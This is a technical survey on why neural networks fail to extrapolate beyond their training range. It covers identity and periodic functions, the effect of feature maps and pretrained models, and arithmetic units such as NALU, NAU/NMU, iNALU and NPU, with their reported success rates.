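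Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, used an even simpler target, the identity function, whose output equals its input. Marcus wrote each number as a row of ten binary digits and gave the network one input unit and one output unit per digit, with ten hidden units. A network trained on all 1,024 rows copied them correctly. Marcus then trained the network only on even numbers, whose last digit is 0. Given ten 1s, it returned nine 1s followed by a 0. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples made no difference.

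The network doesn't learn to copy the tenth input because of how the training rule updates weights. Each step changes a weight by the learning rate times the error signal at the receiving unit times the activation of the sending unit. The tenth input is 0 in every training example, so the weights leaving it stay at their random starting values. The tenth output has a target of 0 in every example, so training only pushes it down. Learning to copy the other nine inputs doesn't help, because the rule doesn't use the errors of the other outputs when it updates the weights into the tenth. The outputs share a hidden layer, but this doesn't make the tenth output start copying.

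In effect the network computed "copy the number if it is even, otherwise subtract 1", which fits the training data as well as "copy the number" does. Marcus calls this a perfectly reasonable induction. The architecture has no bias towards the simpler rule. A network that applied the same weights at every digit position would have that bias, because copying learned at nine positions would carry over to the tenth. Marcus's result is therefore stronger evidence about networks with separate weights for every digit than about gradient training in general.

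More experience with the tenth digit did not help either. Marcus first trained a network to copy all ten digits of both odd and even numbers, then to reverse the digits of even numbers only. It still failed to reverse odd numbers.

Browne (2002), in *Representation and Extrapolation in Multilayer Perceptrons*, also used the identity function and found that the choice of input representation markedly affected extrapolation. Marcus's task shows how this can happen. In binary, every odd number ends in 1, a digit that never appeared in that place during training. If the network instead receives each number as a single quantity, odd numbers require only interpolation, since 7, for example, lies between 6 and 8.

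### The identity function on the number line

In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained small networks to reproduce single numbers between −5 and 5, then tested them on numbers between −20 and 20. Every network had three hidden layers of eight units and trained for 10,000 steps with squared loss. Only the activation function differed, and they averaged the errors of 100 networks for each function.

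The average error rose steeply on both sides of the training range. Sigmoid and tanh networks failed consistently, while activations that can become nearly linear did somewhat better. One of these is the PReLU, a ReLU that multiplies negative sums by a learned slope instead of setting them to zero. If the slope is 1, the unit is exactly linear.

Most of these networks could have done much better with other weights. Two ReLU units give the identity exactly, as max(0, x) − max(0, −x). The tanh function from the previous section, 100 tanh(0.01x), is off by only 0.26 at x = 20. The architecture therefore does not explain large errors between 5 and 20. Neither do the data, since any reasonable preference for simple rules would select y = x. The remaining explanation is training, which produced weights that fit the data but give outputs that depart from y = x outside the training range.

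This seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' success on linear functions, since numbers from −5 to 5 cover both directions on a line. But Xu and colleagues used much wider networks, and the average error over 100 networks can be large because a minority failed badly. Together, the experiments suggest that a ReLU network can learn to continue a straight line, but that small networks don't do so reliably.

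### Periodic functions

A sine wave is harder to extrapolate because it keeps oscillating. In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 units on x, tanh x, sin x and x^2. The training inputs came from [−5, 5] with a gap between −1 and 1, and they repeated each experiment 21 times. Outside the data, the ReLU networks continued in straight lines and the tanh networks levelled off, as the theorems in the previous section would suggest. Neither kind can follow a sine forever, because a sine approaches neither a line nor a constant.

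Within the training range, the same networks can fit periodic curves quite well. Rocha and colleagues trained a ReLU network with twelve units to map an angle to a point on the unit circle, which means learning cosine and sine together. The output was a polygon with twelve corners whose radius was wrong by at most 0.08.

An obvious remedy is to use sin(z) as the activation, but such networks are hard to train. Shifting the sum z by 2π leaves the unit's output unchanged, so the loss has infinitely many local minima. Ziyin and colleagues propose a compromise that they call Snake:

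Snake_a(z) = z + (1/a) sin^2(az),

where a sets the frequency of the wave. Its slope is 1 + sin(2az), which is never negative, so the function never turns back on itself as a sine does.

Two Snake units can produce a pure wave. Give both the same input weight, shift one by π/(2a), and subtract:

Snake_a(x + π/(2a)) − Snake_a(x) = π/(2a) + (1/a) cos(2ax).

The straight-line parts cancel, leaving a cosine and a constant. Ziyin and colleagues prove that a wide enough Snake network can approximate any continuous periodic function over the entire number line. Like the universal approximation theorem, their result guarantees only that suitable weights exist.

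In a demonstration with a = 10, a Snake network trained on a sine continued it at the right frequency but with a slightly wrong amplitude. ReLU and tanh networks fitted the same points but did not continue the repeating pattern. Snake was also about as accurate as ReLU on a more ordinary task, classifying the small photographs in the standard CIFAR-10 dataset.

The main drawback is that someone has to suspect a periodic pattern in advance. Ziyin and colleagues set a to 0.5 by default but recommend values from 5 to 50 for periodic data. They also suggest learning a, and do so in one experiment on weekly temperatures from the island of Minamitorishima. ReLU and tanh networks gave no meaningful extrapolation in that experiment.

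Small errors in training also cause larger prediction errors farther from the training range. If the straight-line parts of the units do not fully cancel and leave a slope of 0.01, the prediction is off by 1 at x = 100. If the learned frequency is 1% too high, the predicted wave is half a cycle ahead after 50 periods and has the wrong sign. Snake does not help with x^2 either, because a network with one hidden layer of Snake units computes a straight line plus waves of limited height.

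### A sine and a polynomial that look alike

Instead of changing the activation, Aguilar and colleagues changed the input. They compared sin x with its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial, the sum of the first five terms of its power series:

T(x) = x − x^3/6 + x^5/120 − x^7/5040 + x^9/362880.

On [−π, π], sin x and the polynomial look identical, with a root-mean-square difference of 0.0016. Sin x is 0 at both π and 3π, but the polynomial is 0.007 at π and about 796 at 3π.

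Aguilar and colleagues trained MLPs with five hidden layers of 256 tanh units on 128 noise-free points of sin x on [−π, π]. They measured the average error on [π, 3π] as a percentage of the average size of the true values, so predicting 0 everywhere would give an error of 100%. The MLP that received x as input had an error of 155.9%, while the one that received the pair (sin x, cos x) had an error of 0.3%. Inside the training range both had an error of 0.3%, so an ordinary test on that range would not have distinguished them.

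The second MLP succeeded because its target was one of its own inputs and the feature map turned extrapolation into interpolation. Since x and x + 2π give the same pair of inputs, the test inputs effectively repeated those used in training. The experiment shows how much depends on the representation, but it provides no evidence that a network can learn on its own that a curve is periodic.

When the data came from the polynomial, the MLP that received x had errors of 100.5% against the polynomial and 154.3% against the sine, almost the same as before, so it had learned neither law. SINDy, a method that looks for a formula with few terms, recovered the polynomial exactly when its list of terms contained the powers of x up to the ninth. With the same list and data from the sine, its error outside the range was more than 9,999%.

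Aguilar and colleagues describe such choices as a three-part commitment to a feature map φ for the inputs, a label map ψ for the outputs, and a class of models M that connects them. The prediction is ψ^(−1)(h(φ(x))), where h is the model chosen from M. If some h in M gives the right answer for every x, and the data determine it uniquely, the extrapolation error is zero. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, but it shows how much they contribute. With sin x and cos x as inputs and linear regression as the model, two noise-free points determine the whole wave, unless the points are a multiple of π apart.

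A slightly wrong assumption built into a network can give a lower error inside the training range than the correct one. In a test with two periodic inputs, Aguilar and colleagues gave the network sines and cosines whose frequency was 10% too low. The root-mean-square error inside the training range was 0.004, compared with 0.008 for the correct frequency. One period further out, the error was 0.258 with the wrong frequency and 0.008 with the correct one. Without any feature map it was 0.554, so even the wrong frequency helped.

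However, applying the correct feature map to only some of the inputs increased the error. In a version with four inputs, the error outside the training range was 0.35 with no feature map, and between 0.50 and 0.60 with the correct map on one, two or three inputs. Always predicting the average would have given an error of 0.25. Mapping only some of the inputs may have failed to help because the target contained a product of all four sines.

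Small experiments like these can establish what caused a difference, because only the feature map changes. They are less informative about the size of the difference. The 155.9% would change with the test interval, since the interval from π to 3π covers exactly one period and an MLP that levels off is closer to a sine at some points than at others. The experiments also don't measure how often the feature map is known in real problems.

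### When the data cannot settle the matter

The first section argued that data from a limited range never determine a law by themselves. Proposition 1 of Aguilar and colleagues quantifies this for noisy data. Suppose an analyst has n measurements from the training range W, each equal to the true law's value plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The true law is either P_1 or P_2, and the analyst knows both formulas. Let ε_W be the root-mean-square difference between the two laws over the training inputs, and let T be any procedure that picks one of them from the data. Then

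min over k of Pr[T picks P_k when P_k is true] ≤ Φ(√n ε_W / (2σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The left side is T's success rate on whichever law it handles worse. The procedure T can be anything that uses only these data, including a comparison of training losses or cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data and tests on it.

The proof reduces the choice to a single number. For given inputs, each law predicts a list of n values, and the distance between the two lists is

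S = √( Σ (P_1(x_i) − P_2(x_i))^2 ).

The best procedure picks the list nearer to the data. Only the noise along the line joining the two lists matters, and it has standard deviation σ. The procedure errs only if this noise moves the data more than halfway to the wrong list, so it is right with probability Φ(S / (2σ)), where S is the distance between the lists. The average of S^2 over random inputs is n ε_W^2. Because Φ(√v / (2σ)) is a concave function of v, the average success rate is at most Φ(√n ε_W / (2σ)).

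With 128 measurements of the sine or the polynomial and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, no procedure can be right more than 54% of the time on both laws, which is barely better than chance. Raising this limit to 95% would take about 42,000 measurements. If the noise is reduced to 0.01, the limit for 128 measurements is 82%. At 0.001, it is so close to 100% that the proposition places practically no limit on accuracy.

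For some pairs, no amount of data helps. The laws x^2 and x^2 + c · max(0, x − 1) are identical on [−1, 1], so ε_W is zero and the limit is 50% for any n and any σ above zero. Comparably short laws usually differ at least slightly inside the range, so the proposition gives a meaningful limit for them only when the noise is large enough to hide the difference.

Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that the proposition is vacuous for their main experiments on single curves. The sine experiment had no noise, so a procedure that knew both the sine and its polynomial would have identified the right one. A statistical limit on telling the two apart therefore cannot explain the failure.

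### A power law and an exponential

Much the same is true of their comparison between x^2 and the exponential 4^(x − 1). The training set had 150 points between 1 and 2, with noise of standard deviation 0.2. The noise was about as large as the gap between the curves, but with 150 points the argument of Φ is about 5.7, so the best procedure would almost never choose the wrong curve.

Taking logarithms of both x and y makes x^2 linear, while the exponential needs only the logarithm of y. With the matching transformation, linear regression had an error of 12.8% on the exponential between 2 and 10, and 3.2% on x^2. With the transformations swapped, the errors were above 9,999% for x^2 and 99.8% for the exponential. The wrong transformations were already noticeable inside the training range, where they raised the error from about 1% to about 3%.

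The exponential is harder to extrapolate even with the right form, because the effect of a small error in the fitted slope grows quickly with x. The middle of the training data is 8.5 away from x = 10. Over that distance, a slope error of 0.01 changes log y by 0.085, and therefore y by about 9%. For x^2, the corresponding distance in log x is 1.9, so the same slope error changes y by about 2%.

Taking logarithms barely helped the MLP on x^2, because it moves the test points closer to the training range but not inside it. Log x runs from 0 to 0.69 in training and goes up to 2.30 in the test. A tanh network tends to flatten over such a distance. The MLP's error of 83.3% is consistent with this flattening, since it corresponds to predictions that average roughly 7 where the true values average 41. Linear regression does not flatten because it can only continue in a straight line.

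With a good feature map, an MLP sometimes does better than linear regression. For sin x · cos 2x, Aguilar and colleagues supplied the sines and cosines of x and 2x. Linear regression had an error of about 82% outside the training range, because the target equals (sin 3x − sin x)/2 and no weighted sum of those inputs gives sin 3x. An MLP could combine the inputs nonlinearly, and its error was 2.5%. As in the first sine experiment, the feature map kept all the test inputs within the range of values seen in training, so the MLP did not have to extrapolate.

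### Models that arrive with a bias

Aguilar and colleagues ran the same tests on two pretrained models without changing their weights. TabPFN predicts one column of a table from the others, using example rows included in its input. TimesFM continues time series. The table gives percentage errors outside the training range for data from the sine and from x^2. "Transformed" means sin x and cos x for the sine, and logarithms for x^2.

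| Model | Sine, raw | Sine, transformed | x^2, raw | x^2, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 155.9 | 0.3 | 85.1 | 83.3 |
| TabPFN | 226.2 | 0.1 | 80.3 | 85.4 |
| TimesFM | 8.9 | 1.0 | 77.7 | 28.3 |

TabPFN behaved much like the MLP. It does not predict far beyond the output values in its examples, so it succeeded only when the transformation made the test inputs similar to the example inputs.

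TimesFM was the only one of the three to continue the raw sine reasonably well. When the data came from the Taylor polynomial instead, it still continued them as a sine, with an error of 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial. This bias toward waves evidently came from pretraining rather than from the input data. It suits most real time series, where daily and yearly cycles are more common than ninth-degree polynomials, but it did not help with x^2.

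### Testing just beyond the border

When several candidate laws fit the training data, a natural way to choose is to test them on a few points slightly outside its range. Aguilar and colleagues compared this method with cross-validation. They sampled 200 points of a sine curve from [−π, 0], with noise of 0.01, and fitted four models by least squares: a combination of sin x and cos x, polynomials of degree seven and nine, and a straight line. They counted the model with the lowest error on [π, 3π] as the right choice.

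Cross-validation selected the correct model in 81.3% of 300 trials and one of the polynomials in the rest. Testing on 100 further points from [0, π] identified the correct model every time. Changing the noise from 0.001 to 1 made little difference to either result.

The perfect score was due in large part to the width of the border region, which was as wide as the training range. Aguilar and colleagues repeated the experiment with narrower border strips. They had calculated that a strip 0.017 wide should contain a gap between the candidates at least as large as the gap inside the training range. But with a strip 0.02 wide, the method was right only 57% to 69% of the time, worse than cross-validation. It became more accurate than cross-validation at a width of 0.16, provided the strip contained at least 25 points, and reached 99% at 0.64, about a fifth of the training range.

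Width alone does not determine success. Aguilar and colleagues found that the results depended mainly on

t_V = √(n_V) · Δ_V / σ,

where n_V is the number of points in the strip and Δ_V is the root-mean-square difference there between the best candidate and its closest rival. This is the same ratio as in Proposition 1, applied to the strip. In all 71 settings with t_V of at least 6, the method beat cross-validation. In 69 of the 73 settings below that, it did not.

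The comparison also favors the border method, which uses 100 measurements from outside the training range that cross-validation does not use. Collecting these measurements already extends the range of the available data. The candidates were also fixed formulas fitted by least squares, so the experiment does not show that the method would find a neural network that extrapolates.

Preferring short descriptions might have worked as well without the extra points. The seventh-degree polynomial has at least five more coefficients than the combination of sine and cosine. By a standard approximation, each coefficient takes half of log2(200), or 3.8 bits, to state, so five take about 19 bits. Five unnecessary coefficients usually save only about 4 bits in describing the errors, so the sine and cosine combination would have the shorter description in nearly every trial. This method can select it only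 because someone included sin x and cos x among the candidate functions.

### Do people do better?

Marcus's argument depends on a contrast with people. In informal tests with a five-digit version of the even-number task, adults consistently completed the pattern by copying the row of 1s, though Marcus reports no numbers for these tests. A more systematic 1997 study by DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel compared people with a neural network model on linear, exponential and quadratic functions. According to Marcus, people could extrapolate all three beyond the range they had practised, but the model could not do so adequately.

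However, someone who continues a quadratic in a straight line will also beat a network that levels off, without having recognized that the curve is a quadratic. To show that people recover the law, researchers would have to compare their answers with a straight-line continuation, far enough out for the line and the quadratic to differ.

People also have a lot of prior experience with curves. An adult who sees points from x^2 has probably learned about squares at school, and one who sees a sine has seen waves before, whereas the MLPs in these experiments started from random weights. TimesFM is in some ways a closer comparison, since it had already been trained on many other curves. Most people shown the Taylor polynomial on [−π, π] would probably make the same mistake and draw a wave.

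## Arithmetic units built to extrapolate

After testing standard networks on the identity function, Trask and colleagues proposed two network layers as a remedy. These layers, called arithmetic units, do exact arithmetic at certain settings of their weights. If training reaches those settings, the layer gives correct answers for numbers of any size. So if a unit fails outside its training range, the reason must be something other than an architecture that cannot express the law.

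### The neural accumulator and NALU

The simpler of the two layers is the neural accumulator, or NAC. It computes weighted sums of its inputs x, with no constant term and no activation:

a = W x, where each weight in W equals tanh(W′) · σ(M′).

Here σ is the sigmoid function, and W′ and M′ are the numbers that training adjusts. They can take any value, but the resulting weight always lies between −1 and 1. Because tanh and σ are nearly flat away from zero, the formula should pull each weight towards −1, 0 or 1. A weight of 1 adds an input, −1 subtracts it, and 0 leaves it out. The weight approaches 1 as W′ and M′ both grow, but never reaches it. It is 0.948 when both are 3, and 0.99995 when both are 10.

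The second layer, the neural arithmetic logic unit or NALU, can also multiply and divide. It has four equations:

a = W x

m = exp(W log(|x| + ε))

g = σ(G x)

y = g · a + (1 − g) · m

The first equation is the accumulator again. The second applies the same weights to the logarithms of the inputs and then exponentiates the result, with a small constant ε to avoid log 0. For two positive inputs and negligible ε, it gives m = x_1^(w_1) · x_2^(w_2). Weights of 1 and 1 multiply the inputs, 1 and −1 divide the first by the second, and 0.5 and 0 give the square root of the first. The third equation defines a gate g, with its own weights G, and the fourth uses g to mix the two results. The output is the sum a when g is 1 and the product m when g is 0.

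The logarithm and the exponential are built into the design, so training only has to find a linear function of the logarithms. This is an example of what Xu and colleagues later called linear algorithmic alignment.

### Why nearly right weights are not enough

If the gate fully selects multiplication and the inputs are 3 and 4, weights of exactly 1 make the log path output exp(log 3 + log 4) = 12. Weights of 0.9 give 12^0.9, or about 9.4, which is 22% too low. For 300 and 400, the same weights give about 37,000 instead of 120,000, which is 69% too low. In general, weights of 1 − δ turn a true product p into p^(1−δ), so for p above 1 the relative error grows with p. The relative error doesn't grow this way for addition, where weights of 0.9 make every sum 10% too low.

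A wrong exponent can be hard to detect in a narrow training range. If a later layer multiplies the output by 1.28, the unit with weights of 0.9 gives the right answer when the product is 12 and is within 2% for all products between 10 and 14. For 300 × 400, however, it gives about 48,000 instead of 120,000. Moving the weights from 0.9 to 1 would reduce the training loss very little, but the unit can't extrapolate correctly without that change.

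### The original tests

In their main test, Trask and colleagues gave networks a list of 100 numbers. The target was a simple operation on two quantities, a and b, each the sum of a fixed section of the list. The network had to learn which numbers to sum and which operation to apply to the sums. In every example in the extrapolation test, at least one of a, b and the answer was larger than it had ever been in training.

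Trask and colleagues reported errors as a percentage of an untrained network's error. Outside the training range, two stacked NALUs scored 0.0 on addition, subtraction, multiplication, squares and square roots, and 0.7 on division. The standard network that did best inside the range scored between 10.1 and 47.0 outside it. The accumulator scored 0.0 on addition and subtraction, but so did a plain linear network.

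The division score is misleading, as Madsen and Johansen pointed out in *Neural Arithmetic Units* (2020). NALU's mean squared error on division rose from 0.06 inside the training range to 0.29 outside it. Its score, which is a percentage of an untrained network's error, was 5.3 inside the range and appeared to improve outside it. The percentage fell only because the untrained network's error rose much more, from 1.2 to 41.6.

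A recurrent version of the test presented the numbers over 10 steps in training and 1,000 in the extrapolation test. NALU again scored 0.0 on everything except division, where its error was more than nine times that of an untrained network. Two of the zeros do not match the raw errors in the paper's appendix, which imply scores of about 0.8 for squares and 0.5 for square roots. Both are still far below the scores of an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, which were 95 or more.

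Trask and colleagues also trained networks to add up the handwritten digits in ten images, giving them only the correct total. On sequences of 1,000 digits, the average error was 57 with an accumulator, 249 with a NALU and 8,812 with an LSTM. A recurrent network of tanh units had an error of 201, lower than NALU's, although it could not identify a single digit. When the networks had to count how often each digit appeared, the errors were 3.3 for the accumulator, 4.2 for NALU and about 198 for the LSTM. The simpler accumulator did better than NALU in both tasks, neither of which needed NALU's extra abilities.

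The benefit was smaller when a network could bypass the unit. In one experiment, an agent in a small grid world had to reach a square at a given time, which was between 5 and 12 steps in training. An agent with an accumulator succeeded for times up to 19 but never arrived for times above 20. A standard agent did worse, arriving at step 12 even when told to arrive later. The agent with the accumulator also received the instruction directly through its LSTM, and Trask and colleagues suspect this limited its extrapolation.

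### Counting successes

In *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance*, Madsen and Johansen (2019) classified each training run as a success or a failure, because an average error does not show how often training finds the right solution. A run succeeded if its error outside the training range was below that of a reference network whose first-layer weights were all wrong by 0.00001. In their standard task, a and b are each the sum of 25 inputs, which are drawn from 1 to 2 in training and from 2 to 6 in the test. The criterion then allows an error of roughly 0.4 on a typical product of 10,000.

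The table shows how many of 100 runs succeeded for each model and operation. Each run had different random starting weights and lasted five million steps.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NALU | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Log path without a gate | – | – | 31 | 0 |
| Accumulator | 100 | 100 | – | – |
| Linear network | 100 | 7 | – | – |

These results are compatible with the original ones, because a single well-chosen run can extrapolate almost perfectly even if most runs fail. Madsen and Johansen attribute the difference to sensitivity to the starting weights. Their criterion is strict enough to count an error of 0.1% as a failure, but the errors in NALU's failed runs are often much larger. Heim, Pevný and Šmídl (2020) trained ten NALUs on a similar multiplication task in *Neural Power Units*, and the median squared error was about 10^83.

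The accumulator's successful runs show that individual weights need not be exact, as long as the computation they perform together is. In those runs, the largest distance between any weight and the nearest of −1, 0 and 1 averaged 0.23. Two layers can compensate for each other. For example, if an input enters two hidden units with weight 0.5 each and the next layer adds those units, the input counts exactly once.

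### What goes wrong in the gradients

In their 2020 paper, Madsen and Johansen traced many of the failures to the formulas themselves. By the chain rule, the gradient for M′ in the accumulator is

∂L/∂M′ = ∂L/∂W · tanh(W′) · σ′(M′),

where L is the loss. Starting weights should average zero, because otherwise signals can grow out of control from layer to layer. But this makes the average of tanh(W′) zero, and with it the expected gradient for M′. Individual gradients are not zero, but their signs are as likely to be wrong as right. There is also a problem near the solution. The gradient for W′ contains the factor 1 − tanh²(W′), which is only about 0.01 at W′ = 3, so progress slows as a weight approaches 1.

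The log path has a more serious problem. Madsen and Johansen estimate its average output before training as

(1 + ½ Var(W) · log²(|μ| + ε))^H,

where H is the number of inputs and μ their average value. For 100 inputs averaging zero, a weight variance of 0.01 and ε = 10^−7, this comes to about 10^36. The estimate relies on a second-order approximation, so the exact figure means little, but the average is above 1 for any ordinary random start and grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Training then begins with enormous outputs and gradients.

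Madsen and Johansen propose two simpler units. The neural addition unit, or NAU, is a weighted sum whose weights train directly, without tanh or σ. After each step, the training procedure moves any weight outside [−1, 1] back to the nearest end of that interval. The neural multiplication unit, or NMU, keeps its weights between 0 and 1 and computes

y = Π (w_i x_i + 1 − w_i).

A weight of 1 includes the input in the product, while a weight of 0 replaces it with 1, which leaves the product unchanged. The NMU uses no logarithms, so it can in principle handle negative inputs. Inexact weights also cause smaller errors. With weights of 0.9, the NMU gives 10.4 for 3 × 4 and about 97,000 for 300 × 400, and its relative error never exceeds 19% for large positive inputs.

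Both units add a penalty to the loss, min(|w|, 1 − |w|) averaged over the weights, which is zero only if every weight is −1, 0 or 1. For the NMU, the penalty starts after a million steps, so that the weights can first move close to the solution.

On the standard task, an NAU followed by an NMU learned multiplication in 98 of 100 runs. It took 1.5 million steps on average, compared with 3.0 million for the successful runs of the log path. The NAU and the accumulator both learned addition and subtraction in every run, but half of the NAU's addition runs succeeded within 18,000 steps, compared with 250,000 for the accumulator. On a smaller problem, (x_1 + x_2)(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4), the NMU succeeded in 94% of runs, NALU in 26% and the log path in 13%.

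Madsen and Johansen also restricted the log path's weights to between 0 and 1, so that it could multiply but not divide. Its success rate on the standard task rose from 31% to 100%, so most of the difficulty in learning multiplication came from the option to divide. However, the restricted log path still failed when the hidden layer was much larger, while the NMU usually succeeded.

### Negative numbers and numbers near zero

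The log path uses absolute values, so it multiplies −3 by 4 to get 12, and its output can never be negative. In *iNALU*, Schlör, Ring and Hotho (2020) improved the NALU by computing the sign separately. Each input contributes a factor sign(x) · |w| + 1 − |w|, which is the input's sign when the weight w is 1 or −1, and 1 when w is 0. Multiplying these factors gives the sign of the result.

The Neural Power Unit, or NPU, of Heim and colleagues gets the sign from complex numbers. The complex logarithm of a negative number is the logarithm of its size plus iπ. Taking the real part of the final result gives, for real weights,

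y = Π |x_i|^(w_i) · cos(π Σ w_i k_i),

where k_i is 1 for negative inputs and 0 for the rest. For −3 × 4 the cosine is −1, and for −3 × −4 it is 1. As before, inexact weights are costly. With weights of 0.9, the second cosine is 0.81, so the answer is 7.6 instead of 12.

Division is difficult because its result grows without bound as the divisor approaches zero. If an input is 0.001, a weight of −1 turns it into a factor of 1,000. Even an input that the unit should ignore can distort the output. If that input is 0 and ε = 10^−7, a weight of −0.1 multiplies the output by about 5. The iNALU therefore limits the exponent in the log path to 20. This makes training more stable, but no product can exceed e^20, about 485 million, so the unit cannot multiply 30,000 by 30,000 however well it is trained.

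Small inputs can also remove the gradient. If an irrelevant input is close to zero and has a positive weight, the whole product is close to zero, whatever the other weights are. The NPU adds a gate for each input that can replace the input with 1. In tests with 100 inputs, these gates lowered the median squared error for multiplication from 3,750 to 4.3. The NMU was still better at multiplication, with an error of 1.7, but it cannot divide. For reciprocals, the NPU had a median error of 10^−7, compared with 1.6 for the NMU and 530 for NALU.

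Heim and colleagues also used the version with real weights to recover an equation from simulated epidemic data. In the true equation, the infection rate is proportional to I^0.5 · S^0.5, where I and S are the numbers of infectious and susceptible people. Most runs did not converge well, and the best one produced I^0.62 · S^0.57. This has the right form, but the exponents are not close enough for long-range extrapolation. If I and S both grew a hundredfold, the true rate would grow by a factor of 100 and the fitted rate by about 240.

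### The gate

NALU also has a gate, g, that selects between adding and multiplying. Madsen and Johansen found that both paths first adapted to the data, and then the gate moved to one of them seemingly at random. A wrong selection is hard to undo because the gradient reaching the multiplying path is proportional to 1 − g. Once g is close to 1, that path receives almost no gradient.

To check whether the paths caused the problem, they placed the same kind of gate between an NAU and an NMU. Only 62% of the runs then learned multiplication, and 37% learned addition. A gate that selected multiplication in about six out of ten runs, whatever the task, would produce roughly these rates. Each output has its own gate, so the chance that every gate is right falls quickly as the number of outputs grows. With ten outputs and a 60% chance for each, it is 0.6%.

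NALU's gate also depends on the inputs, so the unit can switch operations when their signs change. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), a gate that is 0.99 for the inputs 2 and 2 is 0.01 for −2 and −2, and the unit adds the positive pair but multiplies the negative one. Schlör and colleagues replaced this gate with a trained value that is the same for all inputs, and gave the additive and multiplicative paths separate weights.

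A constant gate still has to be almost exactly 0 or 1. At 0.99, the unit gives 7.05 for 3 + 4 but 1,893 for 300 + 400, because it adds 1% of the product to 99% of the sum. The iNALU therefore has a penalty that pushes the gate's parameter towards 20 or −20, which puts the gate within about two parts in a billion of 1 or 0. Similar penalties apply to the parameters behind the weights.

Schlör and colleagues report an example of this penalty's effect. After ten passes through the data for an addition task, an iNALU had a squared error of 0.0006 inside the training range and 4 × 10^11 outside it. Five more passes on the ordinary loss, without the penalty, reduced the error inside the range to 0.00008 but raised the error outside it to 9 × 10^14. Five passes with the penalty brought both errors below 10^−10.

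### Starting weights and training ranges

Success also depends on the parameters' starting values. Schlör and colleagues tried 27 combinations of average starting values for the iNALU's parameters, with many random starts for each. Across these combinations, the share of runs that learned addition ranged from 0% to 100%. One combination worked every time for addition, subtraction and multiplication, but none worked for division. In other experiments, they restarted a run with new random weights up to nine times if the loss had stopped improving. Some division runs then succeeded, but others still failed.

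In *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules*, Mistry, Farrahi and Hare (2022) compared the units on the same, much easier task, with only two inputs and one operation. They trained each unit on nine ranges, such as 1 to 2 or −20 to −10, with 25 random starts per range. In *The Domain Mixed Unit*, Curry (2025) reproduced their figures and added a new unit, the DMU. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the nine ranges. RealNPU is the NPU with real weights only.

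| Unit | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NALU | 46 | 14 | 24 | 0 |
| iNALU | 100 | 88 | 66 | 36 |
| NAU or NMU | 100 | 100 | 94 | – |
| RealNPU | – | – | 26 | 38 |
| DMU | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Success rates differed widely from these averages on some input ranges. NALU learned multiplication in 84% of runs on inputs from 10 to 20, but in none on inputs from 1.1 to 1.2. The RealNPU learned division in every run on inputs from 1 to 2, but in only 4% of runs on inputs from 10 to 20. Heim and colleagues' good results on reciprocals therefore do not carry over to division in general.

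The NMU's formula probably explains its failures on this task. It succeeded in 68% of runs on inputs from −1.2 to −1.1, and in 80% on inputs from −2 to −1. For two inputs near −1.15, the right answer is about 1.3. If both weights start below about 0.47, both factors are positive, and gradient descent can increase the product by moving the weights towards 0. When both weights reach 0, the output is 1, and any move away from 0 at first makes the output worse. Runs can get stuck this way from starting weights below 0.4 for inputs near −1.5, but only from those below about 0.06 for inputs near −15. The starting weights average 0.5, so fewer runs should get stuck as the inputs become more negative. This is consistent with the NMU's success in every run on inputs from −20 to −10.

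Narrow input ranges also make the correct weights hard to learn, because some wrong weights fit almost as well. On inputs from 1.1 to 1.2, replacing the correct weights for addition, 1 and 1, with 1.1 and 0.9 adds only 0.00002 to the mean squared error. On inputs from 10 to 20, the same change adds 0.17. Noise-free data from the narrow range still determine the correct weights, but the gradient towards them is very small.

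Irrelevant inputs make this worse, because in a narrow range they are almost interchangeable with the relevant ones. When Mistry and colleagues added eight irrelevant inputs to the addition task, the NAU failed on the ranges from 1.1 to 1.2 and from −1.2 to −1.1. On Madsen and Johansen's multiplication task with 100 inputs, no model succeeded on inputs from 1.1 to 1.2.

### Recent units and practical use

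Curry's DMU is the only unit in the table that succeeded in every run (900 of 900), but its task was easier because Curry fixed the weights on the two inputs in advance. They were 1 and 1 for addition and multiplication, and 1 and −1 for subtraction and division. Training only had to set the gate between ordinary numbers and logarithms. Curry reports that convergence is much less reliable when the unit also has to learn the input weights, because the loss then has many saddle points, flat places where gradient descent can stall.

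The paper's printed equations add the absolute values of the inputs, which would make −2 + (−3) equal 5. This conflicts with its perfect scores on negative ranges, which presumably come from code that handles signs differently.

Researchers still compare newer methods with NALU. *The Extrapolation Power of Implicit Models* (2024) uses it as the specialised baseline for addition and subtraction outside the training range, alongside LSTMs and transformers.

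Evidence of routine use of these units outside research is hard to find. Mistry and colleagues list research systems that contain a NALU or an accumulator, including ones that predict vehicle paths, count cells in images and schedule video streams. *Machine Learning Enabled Scalable Performance Prediction of Scientific Codes* (2020) uses NALU to help predict how long scientific programs will run. In several of these systems the unit receives the outputs of another network, and it's unclear whether the unit performs recognisable arithmetic on them.

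The primer also describes cases where NALU did not help. In one study, it failed to extrapolate when predicting the far-infrared light of galaxies from shorter wavelengths. Another study estimated that a NALU built in hardware for addition would need 17 times the area of an ordinary digital adder. Curry suggests placing arithmetic units inside language models so they could calculate without an external tool, but leaves this to future work. An external calculator already gives exact answers, so a learned unit would have to offer some other advantage, such as speed or a clearer view of the model's calculations.

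### How far better training helps

The synthetic arithmetic tests used noiseless data and a practically unlimited number of training examples. The units could express the right operation, except where their design excluded it. Within the log path, only the correct exponents reproduce a product throughout a training range. The failure of 69 of 100 log-path runs to learn multiplication was therefore due to the training process, not the data or the architecture.

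The evidence gives considerable support to the view that these failures reflect poor training methods rather than a limit of gradient descent. The NMU raised the success rate on multiplication from 31% to 98%, and the iNALU's penalty reduced an enormous extrapolation error to a negligible one. Even a 31% success rate is not a serious obstacle when runs take little compute, since ten independent runs would include at least one success about 98% of the time.

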